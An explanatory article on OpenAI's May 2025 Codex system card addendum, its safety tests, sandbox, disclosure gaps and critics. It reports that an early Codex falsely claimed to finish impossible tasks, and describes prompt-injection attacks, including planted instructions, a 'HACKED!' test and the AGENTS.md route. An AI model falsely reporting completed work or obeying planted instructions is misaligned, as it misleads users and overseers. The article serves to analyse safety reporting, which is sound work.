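# OpenAI's Codex system card addendum of May 2025

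## What OpenAI published with Codex

A system card is a developer's public report on an AI model or product. It describes the safety tests the developer ran, their results, and the safeguards in place. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists system cards alongside datasheets, model cards and factsheets as formats meant to help outsiders study and oversee AI systems. OpenAI also issues addenda, which are shorter reports that add to an existing card and rely on it for whatever they do not repeat. It was still issuing them in late 2026, according to its *Deployment safety* page, which collects the company's cards.

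OpenAI released Codex, its cloud-based coding agent, on 16 May 2025 and published the eight-page *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) the same day. The original 33-page system card (OpenAI, 2025) had come out on 16 April with two new reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Codex CLI, an open-source coding tool that runs in the terminal of a user's own computer, was also released on 16 April (Fortune, 2025). The names are easy to confuse. In *OpenAI Codex*, a blog note from the day Codex launched, Willison (2025) counted four OpenAI products called Codex, including a coding model from 2021.

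### How Codex carries out a task

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, for example by running commands and editing files. Definitions vary. When choosing products for their index, Staufer and colleagues looked for systems that work with little supervision, break a broad goal into parts, change something in their surroundings and adapt to loosely worded instructions.

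At launch, Codex ran on codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI trained further on real coding tasks using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI wanted codex-1 to write code that resembles what human programmers write, follow instructions closely, and run tests repeatedly until they pass.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Codex* (2025), describes the product from the user's side. The user types a request in ChatGPT and clicks "Code" to request a change or "Ask" to ask about the codebase. OpenAI's servers then set up a container, a closed computing environment also called a sandbox, and load it with a copy of the user's code. During setup, the container can reach the internet to download the software packages the code depends on. The connection then closes and codex-1 starts work. It can read and edit files and run commands, including tests and tools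 that check code for errors. A task takes between 1 and 30 minutes. The user can watch, but in the launch version could not redirect the agent during a task.

When Codex finishes, it saves its changes inside the container and shows the user a log of its actions and a diff, a line-by-line view of what it changed. OpenAI trained codex-1 to link statements in its final message to the files it modified and the commands it ran. The user can ask for revisions, copy the result to a local machine, or open a pull request, the usual way to propose a change on the code-hosting site GitHub for others to approve.

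OpenAI also released some technical documentation outside the addendum. The launch post reproduces codex-1's system message, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's request. Willison noted that OpenAI had shared the full configuration file for the environment where Codex runs code.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

The addendum begins with general tests of the model. OpenAI did not intend codex-1 as a chatbot, but the model can hold a conversation, so OpenAI ran its standard refusal test on it. The test covers 13 categories of forbidden content, and the addendum lists the results beside o3's. Each score is the share of answers that an automated grader judged not to break OpenAI's content policy. Both models scored 1 in seven categories, including illicit advice and self-harm, and codex-1 scored slightly lower than o3 in the other six.

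| Category | codex-1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.98 | 1 |
| Hate | 0.97 | 1 |
| Personal data, semi-restricted | 0.96 | 1 |
| Personal data, restricted | 0.98 | 1 |

These gaps are small, and the test is easy. Four months later, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which covers codex-1's successor GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI called its standard refusal tests "relatively saturated" and replaced them with a harder set modelled on real use. o3's score on threatening harassment was 0.99 in the old test and 0.666 in the new one. The codex-1 figures are therefore decent evidence that the extra coding training had not removed o3's basic refusals, but weak evidence about how codex-1 handles harder cases.

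OpenAI also tested codex-1 against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On StrongReject, an academic collection of such attacks, codex-1 scored 0.98 and o3 0.97.

### Four risks and their safeguards

Most of the addendum concerns Codex as a product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on the design of system cards, criticises most published cards for describing only the model and omitting the controls around it, such as isolation. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30 agents in their index. The Codex addendum describes the sandbox and includes several safety tests that OpenAI built for coding work.

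OpenAI names four risks and matches safeguards to each.

| Risk | Safeguards | Test result for codex-1 |
|---|---|---|
| A user gives Codex a harmful task | Safety training; no internet access; monitoring | Malware requests refused: 0.97 (synthetic), 0.98 (expert-written) |
| Codex makes a coding mistake | No internet access; isolated files; user review | None |
| Codex falsely claims to have finished | Safety training; user review | Correct admission: 0.85, up from 0.15 |
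| Someone plants a prompt injection | Safety training; no internet access; isolated files; user review | Attacks ignored: 0.98 |

Three of the four rows depend partly on codex-1 having no internet access while it worked, a restriction that OpenAI made optional on 3 June. The restriction stops a malicious user from having Codex flood a website with traffic or break into a remote machine, and it keeps an honest mistake from wiping a remote database. It also helps against prompt injection, because codex-1 cannot read a web page containing malicious instructions and, if an attack arrives by another route, cannot send the user's code to anyone.

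#### Harmful tasks

OpenAI's main worry about harmful tasks was malware. It already had training data that taught its models to refuse requests such as building a website to sell illegal drugs. For codex-1, it wrote a more detailed policy on malicious software and generated artificial prompts, code snippets and environments to train on. Some legitimate work, such as programming the core of an operating system, uses the same techniques as malware, and OpenAI wanted the model to help with that work while refusing to write malware. Codex-1 refused at a rate of 0.97 on a large synthetic benchmark and 0.98 on a smaller set of cases from OpenAI's own policy experts. Two automated monitors watch for malware requests and other forbidden tasks, but the addendum gives no figures on how well they work.

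Both malware scores measure only refusals. A model that refused every request involving low-level code would score 1 on both, and the addendum gives no figure for legitimate requests that codex-1 wrongly refused. The parent card reports such a figure for o3's general refusals, so OpenAI had a method for measuring this.

#### Coding mistakes

Codex can write buggy or insecure code, and this is the only risk for which the addendum contains no test. The two sandbox measures limit the damage a mistake can do while the task is running, but they don't protect against flaws in finished code that a user accepts and uses. The only listed safeguard against those flaws is the user's own review. In the launch post, OpenAI called it "essential" that users check all agent-generated code before they merge or run it.

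#### False claims of completion

In early testing, OpenAI gave Codex extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist. Codex often reported that it had completed them. This is a serious defect for users who hand over work and come back twenty minutes later, because they read the report first.

In response, OpenAI trained codex-1 in a new way, using real coding environments that it had damaged and artificial ones with similar faults, such as a missing key file or a task that refers to a different repository from the one in the container. During reinforcement learning, codex-1 lost reward when its report did not match its actions and gained reward when it correctly pointed out a missing resource, a limit of the environment or its own uncertainty. In OpenAI's tests on a synthetic set of such broken environments, the rate at which the model correctly stated that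 it could not complete a task rose from 0.15 before the training to 0.85 after it.

That is the largest improvement in the addendum, and the only result with a before and an after. At 0.85, about 15 of every 100 such test tasks still end without a correct admission. OpenAI does not break those 15 down, so some may be plain false claims of success and others something vaguer. The rate does not carry over directly to ordinary use, because the test consists entirely of artificial tasks that cannot be done, and the training used the same sort of fault. Users with ordinary, solvable tasks would run into the problem far less often. The launch post is still more confident than the rate supports. OpenAI wrote there that the agent "explicitly communicates these issues" when it is uncertain or faced with failing tests.

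#### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent reads to make the agent act against its user's instructions. For example, a downloaded software package might contain a comment instructing a coding agent to add a backdoor. With internet access cut off, OpenAI saw three remaining places where such text could appear: the user's GitHub repository, its dependencies, and the environment the user had configured.

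OpenAI trained codex-1 to ignore planted instructions and built a new set of attacks to test it. Some tried to make the model abandon its task. Others told it to do something specific later, such as give "HACKED!" as its final answer. codex-1 ignored 98% of the attacks. The two examples are mild compared with the harms the addendum names, which include leaked code, deleted data and hidden backdoors. The network sandbox protects against leaks, but a backdoor would be inside the code the user asked for, where only the model's training and the user's review could stop it.

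The addendum does not address a further complication, which is that some text in a repository is meant to steer the agent. Developers can add files called AGENTS.md that tell Codex how to test the code and what style to use. The system message in OpenAI's launch post tells codex-1 that it must obey these files unless a direct instruction overrides them. An attacker who can edit one therefore has a more promising place to put malicious instructions than a stray comment. It is not clear from the description whether any of the test attacks used this route.

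### The Preparedness section

The last section, three short paragraphs long, covers severe risks under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for such risks. The framework has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards before deployment once a model's capability reaches the High threshold.

OpenAI refers readers to the o3 system card for an assessment of o3's capabilities. It states that the additional training improved coding style and safety "without substantially changing its frontier capability profile". As evidence, it says codex-1 performs similarly, "e.g. on SWE-bench metrics", to the original o3 model announced in December 2024. SWE-bench is a set of real software problems from GitHub that a model has to fix. OpenAI also reports that its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews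 test results, determined that codex-1 does not reach the High threshold in any of the three categories.

The addendum includes no SWE-bench score and no codex-1 result for any Tracked Category. If extra training on software engineering left a software engineering score roughly unchanged, a large gain in biology would be surprising. But in the parent card, SWE-bench appears only among the tests for AI self-improvement, so it bears directly on only one of the three categories.

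The choice of comparison is also odd. OpenAI took its capability results from the parent card, which assesses the o3 released in April, but argued that codex-1 was similar to the o3 previewed in December. OpenAI confirmed that these were different models, according to *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests and had tried both versions. The published evidence is therefore not enough to connect codex-1 to the model whose card the addendum relies on, though this does not suggest that codex-1 was dangerous.

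### What is missing

The addendum includes no safety tests of codex-1 by outside organisations, although the parent card includes several of o3. The launch post mentions external testers, including the networking company Cisco and the self-driving truck company Kodiak, but OpenAI describes them as trying the product on their own engineering work.

The addendum also gives no sample sizes, so readers cannot tell whether the six lower scores reflect a real decline or a handful of prompts. In the parent card, o4-mini's score of 0.93 on extremist propaganda looked poor, but OpenAI explained that the category had only 30 prompts, of which the model had refused 28. In a set that small, one bad answer moves the score by 0.03, as much as the gap between codex-1 and o3 on hate.

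The addendum gives no o3 scores for malware or prompt injection. The codex-1 scores are high, but without that comparison readers can't tell how much the new training contributed. In September, OpenAI used the codex-1 scores as a baseline for GPT-5-Codex. It reported that GPT-5-Codex scored 1 on the expert-written malware cases, up from 0.98, and 0.98 on prompt injection, the same as codex-1.

The addendum reports no results for a second new model, which OpenAI released on 16 May in the same launch post. OpenAI described it as "a smaller version of codex-1, a version of o4-mini", made for Codex CLI. It immediately became that tool's default model, and developers could also use it through OpenAI's programming interface under the name codex-mini-latest. OpenAI's model page, *codex-mini-latest*, confirms that it is a fine-tuned o4-mini and now marks it as deprecated. Although the addendum has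 o4-mini in its title, all its scores are for codex-1 or o3, and the Safety Advisory Group's finding names only codex-1.

The sandbox section is relevant to this smaller model because it lists harms that would become possible if Codex ran on a user's local computer, such as accidentally deleting files or botching a change to the machine's settings. OpenAI treats these harms as hypothetical because the cloud container rules them out. Codex CLI, however, does run on the user's local computer, and OpenAI described the sandbox that confines the agent there in the September addendum.

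## How observers judged the documentation

Few people outside OpenAI wrote about the Codex addendum when it came out. Those who did approved of OpenAI publishing it at all, did not mind that it was short, and asked for more detail on severe risks. Most criticism of OpenAI's safety reporting that spring was about two other releases, GPT-4.1 and deep research, and came before Codex launched. Broader assessments came later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded OpenAI as a company in July 2025, and Staufer and colleagues compared Codex with 29 other agents in February 2026.

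### The case for a short addendum

OpenAI published the addendum on the day Codex launched, though it could have argued that a research preview running on an already documented model didn't need a report. Most of the addendum covered what was new. It also disclosed that an early version falsely claimed to have completed tasks, a problem users would have struggled to measure themselves. Readers can credit OpenAI for publishing the 85% rate of honest reporting even if they think that rate is too low.

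If codex-1's capabilities really were close to o3's, repeating the parent card's biology tests would have made the addendum longer, and users would have learned little about Codex from them. The weak point is the assumption that the models were close, which OpenAI supported with a mention of SWE-bench and the verdict of its Safety Advisory Group, a body outsiders knew little about. A month earlier Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, had reported that OpenAI's head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role and that the company had moved all safety governance under the group. The new Preparedness Framework did not name the group's members, although a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal led it. A former employee described safety procedures inside the company as "very siloed".

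The addendum gives the group's verdict on codex-1 in one sentence, and readers had no way to check it. A table of codex-1's scores in the three Tracked Categories would have added at most one page to the eight-page document. None of this suggests that the group was wrong about codex-1.

### GPT-4.1 and deep research

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company said the model would not get a separate card because it was "not a frontier model", meaning one of the most capable systems. Obsolete contrasted this with deep research, a web-searching tool that OpenAI had launched weeks before publishing its safety report. That report described deep research as a frontier model, so even models with that label did not always get a card on time. In July, Fortune (2025) still listed OpenAI and Google as companies that had released models ahead of their system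 cards.

The best evidence that the missing GPT-4.1 card mattered came from SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, SplxAI's researchers built a financial-adviser chatbot with 11 security rules they had already used to test the previous model, GPT-4o. They ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Adding OpenAI's prompting advice to the old instructions did not fix this and sometimes raised the error rate. The researchers got better results by writing a new prompt that followed OpenAI's advice, but this took them four to five hours.

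SplxAI's test partly measures how badly instructions written for one model carry over to another, but that is a real risk for businesses that upgrade. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, expected many to upgrade because OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o. He could see the consistency in OpenAI's distinction between frontier and fine-tuned models but thought it made little sense for a model marketed that way. On this view, customers' need for safety information depends on how widely they will use a model and for what, so a model well short of the frontier can still need a system card.

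Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a narrower objection that April. Adler was "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated its Preparedness Framework but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The new version had dropped a promise to test models fine-tuned to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and thought it better for OpenAI to remove a promise than to break it, but complained that the company had not been clear about dropping this one.

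Other critics worried about the testing itself. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was cutting safety testing from months to days. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said in CyberScoop that AI companies seemed to be "cutting more and more corners on safety". An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and disputed that such descriptions were fair.

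All these objections predate Codex's launch by about a month. The complaint about late or missing system cards does not apply to codex-1, because OpenAI published its addendum on launch day. Adler's objection is more relevant, because codex-1 was a fine-tuned model and software engineering skills overlap with hacking skills. But the promise Adler had in mind covered models tuned for dangerous subjects, and OpenAI tuned codex-1 for ordinary programming.

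### OpenAI's reply

When CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policy, a spokesperson pointed to the new Preparedness Framework and a 2023 post on AI governance. The framework focuses on severe harms and on deployments that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and pose risks not addressed in an existing safeguards report. In the post, OpenAI had said it would prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

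Codex would probably have been exempt under both criteria. The Safety Advisory Group had placed codex-1 below the High threshold, and if the model was about as capable as o3, it was not clearly ahead of the existing frontier, which included o3. OpenAI therefore did more for Codex than the test it had described to CyberScoop required, and it deserves credit for that.

The same exercise shows a problem with the test. Both passages are about how capable a model is, but Codex's new risks came mostly from the product letting the model read other people's text, run commands and report on its own work. A company that followed the test strictly could have skipped the sections on prompt injection and false completion, which are the most useful in the addendum. OpenAI did not explain why Codex got a report and GPT-4.1 did not. It also did not apply one rule to everything it launched on 16 May, since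 it released the smaller model for Codex CLI without publishing separate scores for it.

Two days before the Codex launch, OpenAI opened a safety evaluations hub, a web page with test results for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* explains that OpenAI planned to update the hub periodically, whereas its system cards describe models only at launch. The hub covers false statements, harmful content, jailbreaks and how well models follow instructions. OpenAI called the contents a "snapshot" and a subset of its results, and referred readers to the system cards for more. Engadget pointed out that OpenAI both runs the tests and decides which results to share.

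The hub did supply some of what critics had wanted for GPT-4.1. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reports that the model scored 0.99 on refusing unsafe requests and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, which tests models against published attacks. eWeek described the StrongReject result as weaker than those of o3 and GPT-4o mini. The hub may score this test differently from the Codex addendum, in which codex-1 got 0.98. Developers had already been able to build on GPT-4.1 for a month and would have wanted to know about the low score on the first day, so the people who had asked for a card were partly vindicated.

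The hub would have been a poor substitute for the addendum in documenting an agent. Codex users cannot use a harmful-content score to judge the container the agent runs in, or whether the agent reports its work truthfully.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades seven AI companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including information sharing. Six outside experts reviewed evidence collected between 24 March and 24 June 2025, during which OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and Codex. The published grades are averages of the experts' marks.

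| Company | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | C |
| Google DeepMind | B | C- |
| xAI | C+ | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu AI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |

OpenAI's B in this area is well above its overall grade. The B is compatible with the complaints of that spring because no indicator in the area measures whether a system card comes out on time or how complete it is, so a company could release every model without a card and lose little. The indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave, reports serious incidents, takes part in a G7 reporting scheme, and answered the institute's own survey.

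The Future of Life Institute grades the quality of safety testing separately, under risk assessment, where OpenAI received a C. The grade does not cover Codex because the institute assessed flagship models. One reviewer criticized the industry because companies usually fail to explain how a given test relates to a given risk, and that criticism would also fit the addendum's reliance on SWE-bench.

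### Codex in the AI Agent Index

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 45 fields of public information for each of 30 agents, and found nothing for 17% of the 1,350 fields. Each agent had eight safety fields, and 56% of these (135 of 240) were empty. The share of empty safety fields was 66% for agents that automate business workflows, 60% for browser agents, and 44% for the chat group, which includes Codex. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had disclosed no internal safety results.

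Staufer and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as on the underlying model. Nine of the 30 agents they studied had published capability benchmarks, often without matching safety results. They call this selective disclosure a weaker form of "safety-washing" and suggest that voluntary reporting may not be enough.

The paper lists Codex as one of only four agents with agent-specific system cards, along with ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index's *Codex* page has six of its eight safety fields filled, compared with an average of 3.5 across all the agents. The fields for bug bounties and known incidents are empty.

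These counts measure disclosure only. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and an empty field means they found no public information, so the developer may have done the work privately. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. OpenAI also had an advantage over many other developers because it controlled the model, the agent software and the cloud container, and could test them together. A company that builds on someone else's model cannot inspect everything its product depends on.

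#### Two cards or four

The paper is inconsistent about how many agents have such cards. Its findings and discussion both list four, including Codex and Claude Code, but its case study of ChatGPT Agent describes that product as one of two in the index with a "dedicated agent-specific system card", the other being Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The case study's count may include only standalone cards, which would exclude the addenda that OpenAI issued for Codex in May, September and December 2025. But Staufer and colleagues do not draw that distinction, and OpenAI refers to a "GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card" from November 2025, which complicates this explanation. The case study may instead use an earlier count. The four-agent figure is safer to cite because it appears twice in the body of the paper and again among the key findings in its introduction.

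#### Which addendum the index credits

More seriously, the Codex entry does not rely on the May addendum. It gives Codex's release date as 16 May 2025, but it quotes page 10 of an addendum for safeguards and cites pages 15 and 16 for outside testing. The May addendum has only eight pages, and the September addendum for GPT-5-Codex has seven.

The source is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a 21-page document dated 18 December that covers a later model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The quoted phrase "scaling up our monitoring and enforcement pipeline" is on page 10, and pages 15 and 16 describe tests by Irregular, an AI security company. The entry also lists "data destruction" among the risks OpenAI evaluated, and the December addendum has a section on that risk.

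Using the December document was reasonable, because the index describes agents as they stood at the end of 2025. But the entry is confusing because it combines facts from different stages of the product. It lists the launch date of the cloud service alongside a description of Codex CLI, the local tool, and a recommendation to use GPT-5. This may be because each annotator handled certain categories of fields across all 30 agents, so nobody had to write a whole entry.

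The credit for outside testing therefore belongs to documentation that OpenAI published seven months after launch, though a reader who goes by the release date could easily apply it to codex-1. Even for December the credit needs qualifying, because Irregular gave GPT-5.2-Codex hacking challenges through OpenAI's programming interface, with settings chosen to get the best performance. The results show how capable the model was at offensive security, but not whether the Codex product was safe to use with its sandbox and default settings. Staufer and colleagues say, however, that their annotations covered only the agents and left out features of the underlying models.

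The May addendum arguably deserves credit for covering tests of the agent itself, because it reports results on prompt injection and on false claims of having completed a task. The much longer December addendum reports no results on either.

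## Whether the addendum kept OpenAI's promises

By May 2025, when Codex launched, OpenAI had made four public promises about safety reporting that might apply to it. In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies agreed to voluntary commitments that the White House had coordinated, including one on public reports about new models. In May 2024 it and 15 other organisations signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In February 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris, it described its practice of publishing system cards in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. In April 2025 it listed what it would disclose about severe risks in section 5.2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

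None of the four promises sets a deadline for reporting on a model like codex-1 or requires a standalone card, meaning a system card issued under a product's own name. OpenAI therefore didn't break any of them by choosing an addendum. The open questions are whether each promise covered codex-1 and whether the addendum contained enough to meet those that did.

| Promise | Key wording | Did it cover codex-1? | What the addendum supplied | Result |
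|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope" | Probably not | Safety tests, attack results and one serious limitation, but nothing on fairness or bias | Probably not owed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Provide public transparency" on how the company assesses and manages risks | Probably, if codex-1 matched o3 | Safeguards and tests of them; capabilities mostly by reference to o3 | Kept in broad terms |
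| Paris update, February 2025 | "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems" | Arguably | An addendum on launch day | Kept |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | For "major deployments", results including "capability evaluations for each Tracked Category" | Unclear | A verdict and a comparison with o3, but no codex-1 results by category | Incomplete, if owed |

### The White House commitment

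The 2023 commitments cover a generative model only if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", for example more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model available at the time.

If the frontier means the best models of July 2023, codex-1 was in scope, since it was a version of o3, which was far ahead of GPT-4. If the frontier moves with each release, codex-1 was in scope only if it was more powerful than o3, which had come out a month earlier, and OpenAI's position was that the two were about equal. The second reading is more natural, because a frontier fixed in 2023 would soon have brought almost every new model into scope, including small and cheap ones, and the word "current" would have added little.

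The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which other companies signed in September 2023, defines its scope differently, by comparing a new model with the same company's most advanced one. OpenAI did not sign that version, but it would have led to the same answer, because codex-1 was not clearly more advanced than OpenAI's o3.

If OpenAI's promises covered codex-1, the addendum alone did not fulfill them. The companies agreed that their reports should cover safety evaluations, limitations that affect appropriate use, societal risks such as unfairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The addendum includes safety evaluations and adversarial results, and its figures on false claims of completion describe a limitation, but it does not discuss fairness or bias.

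Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored 16 companies on their public documents. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83.3%, against an average of 53.3%. It did less well on public reporting, where it met five of seven items:

- capabilities: met
- limitations: not met
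- appropriate uses: not met
- inappropriate uses: met
- safety evaluations: met
- societal risks: met
- adversarial testing: met

OpenAI did not get the point for limitations because the system card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, described safety problems but did not comprehensively describe what the model did badly. It also did not get the point for appropriate uses, because its usage policies listed only prohibited uses.

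The 83.3% figure does not cover Codex. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, more than four months before Codex launched, and for items about a particular model they assessed each company's flagship. None of the seven reporting items measures whether a report came out on time.

Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic all seven reporting points for Claude 3.5, based on an addendum and the older Claude 3 model card. The limitations and intended uses came from the older card, so they evidently accepted reporting split between two documents. But Anthropic's addendum also contained new results on catastrophic risks, including cybersecurity and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help).

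Microsoft and Nvidia both lost the point for safety evaluations because their reports had no results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By that standard, the Codex addendum could have earned the point only if the scorers had accepted o3's results as evidence about codex-1.

### The Seoul and Paris statements

The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Matching is enough, so OpenAI's claim that codex-1 performed about as well as o3 probably puts it under the Seoul commitments but outside the White House one. Codex-1 was a version of o3 that could still hold an ordinary conversation, so OpenAI would have a weak case for calling it a specialist rather than a general-purpose model.

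The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, considering a model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They also promised to be open about how they do this, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The addendum covers the setting and the safeguards well, describing the container and giving test scores for several protections, but it gives much less detail on capabilities.

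Another Seoul commitment is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. The addendum doesn't cover this, but the commitment doesn't apply to each release separately, and the Preparedness Framework describes when OpenAI would use outside evaluators. The only deadline in the Seoul text was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. OpenAI had adopted its first one in 2023.

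The Paris statement is the easiest to satisfy because it describes what OpenAI "regularly" does, so one missing card would not have disproved it. It is also narrower than what OpenAI had told the British government's AI summit in October 2023. OpenAI (2023) wrote that it published system cards "for new AI systems that we deploy", and pointed to cards it had released before the image generator DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's vision features reached ChatGPT users. That wording covered Codex, which was plainly a new AI system. By February 2025 the wording was "new frontier AI systems", and it is arguable whether Codex was one.

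The strongest argument for a standalone Codex card is that the Paris update's list of examples includes Operator, a web-browsing agent that had received its own card in January 2025. This was a recent precedent for giving an agent a separate card, but it was not a promise to do so again, and the addendum served much of the same purpose as a card. OpenAI could be exact about timing when it wanted to, as it was in the same update when it said it would publish a card for deep research before expanding access to it.

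### What section 5.2 requires

Section 5.2 contains the most specific of the four promises. For major deployments, OpenAI said it would release information about its Preparedness Framework results, and it named four things the information would include.

The addendum describes refusal, malware and prompt-injection tests, which are ordinary product tests rather than tests for severe risks. The only severe-risk test it names is SWE-bench, and readers cannot tell whether OpenAI ran any others.

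The clearest gap is in capability evaluations for each Tracked Category. The addendum reports none for codex-1 and refers readers to the parent card for o3's results. Section 5.2 neither allows nor forbids a developer to reuse another model's results.

**Reasoning for the deployment decision.** OpenAI supplied this in outline, through its comparison with o3 and the Safety Advisory Group's verdict.

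OpenAI must also disclose anything else about a model's development or capabilities that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". Only OpenAI knows what was decisive, so nobody outside the company can check whether it kept this promise. The addendum does explain what the extra training was for.

OpenAI must also provide information about safeguards against severe harm for models beyond the High threshold. It had placed codex-1 below that threshold, so this requirement did not apply.

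#### The wording that favours OpenAI

The framework never defines "major deployments". The nearest guide is section 3.2, which sets out when the framework applies at all. The general test is the one OpenAI had cited to CyberScoop, a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. OpenAI also gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3
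- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates or distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly significant gains in capability

If OpenAI was right about codex-1's capabilities, Codex doesn't clearly fit any of these. The third comes closest, because letting a model run commands on a user's code is a real change in deployment. But the framework is about harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and running the model in a container without internet access makes such harms less likely. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

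The group's verdict on codex-1 makes this defence harder to assess, because the addendum does not make clear what the verdict was based on. Under section 3.3, every covered model goes through automated capability tests before deployment, and the group receives a report of the results. If OpenAI treated codex-1 as covered, it should have had test results that it could have published. Otherwise, the group may have reasoned from o3's results instead.

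OpenAI may also redact or summarise its disclosures, but only "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". OpenAI had published o3's SWE-bench score a month earlier, so it is hard to see why it needed to leave codex-1's out of the addendum.

#### Footnote 6

A footnote to section 3.2 seems to describe codex-1 almost exactly. It covers models that OpenAI fine-tunes from a model it has already found to be below the High threshold. Such models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly.

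The footnote concerns safety measures and does not mention disclosure. OpenAI can cite it to explain why codex-1 needed no new safeguards against severe harm and, because it belongs to the section on the scope of testing, perhaps also why codex-1 needed few new tests. Neither explanation justifies leaving out which tests OpenAI had run. If it had run none in the Tracked Categories, it could have said so in one sentence, and readers would have known that the group's verdict depended on o3's results.

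OpenAI can reasonably argue that Codex was not a major deployment as the framework uses the term, so a breach of section 5.2 is not established. In ordinary English, though, a newly trained model running a new coding agent sounds like a major deployment. On that reading, the addendum left out the item outsiders most needed to check the verdict.

### What the same release would owe today

Since January 2026, California law has required some of this reporting. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report no later than the moment it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an older one. The developer may include this information in "a larger document, including a system card or model card".

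Every report must cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the act defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- the results of those assessments
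- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow their own safety framework

The Codex addendum would meet SB 53's timing requirement because OpenAI published it on launch day, and the act does not require a standalone card. OpenAI would have to add a few lines, including one on outside evaluators even if there were none. It might not have to add any test scores, since the act requires summaries. SB 53 may therefore require less detail about capabilities than section 5.2 does. The act is stricter about omissions, because a developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

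The act might not apply to codex-1. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total for codex-1 would therefore include the computing used to train o3. OpenAI did not publish a figure for codex-1, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exceeded the threshold.

The act also does not define "substantially modified". It leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description. OpenAI named its *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, as the document that meets this part of the law, but it contains no definition either. In the framework's section on model reporting, OpenAI says it will record its risk assessments in a model report and publish details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". This promise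 is clearer on timing than any OpenAI had made by May 2025, but it still does not commit OpenAI to a particular format.

The framework is more specific about models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says it will update a model report if the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples include further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, and new uses or integrations that materially increase risk. For Codex, OpenAI both trained o3 further and built a new product around the result. OpenAI itself would first judge whether these changes were material, and it could still argue, as it did in 2025, that the model was much the same.

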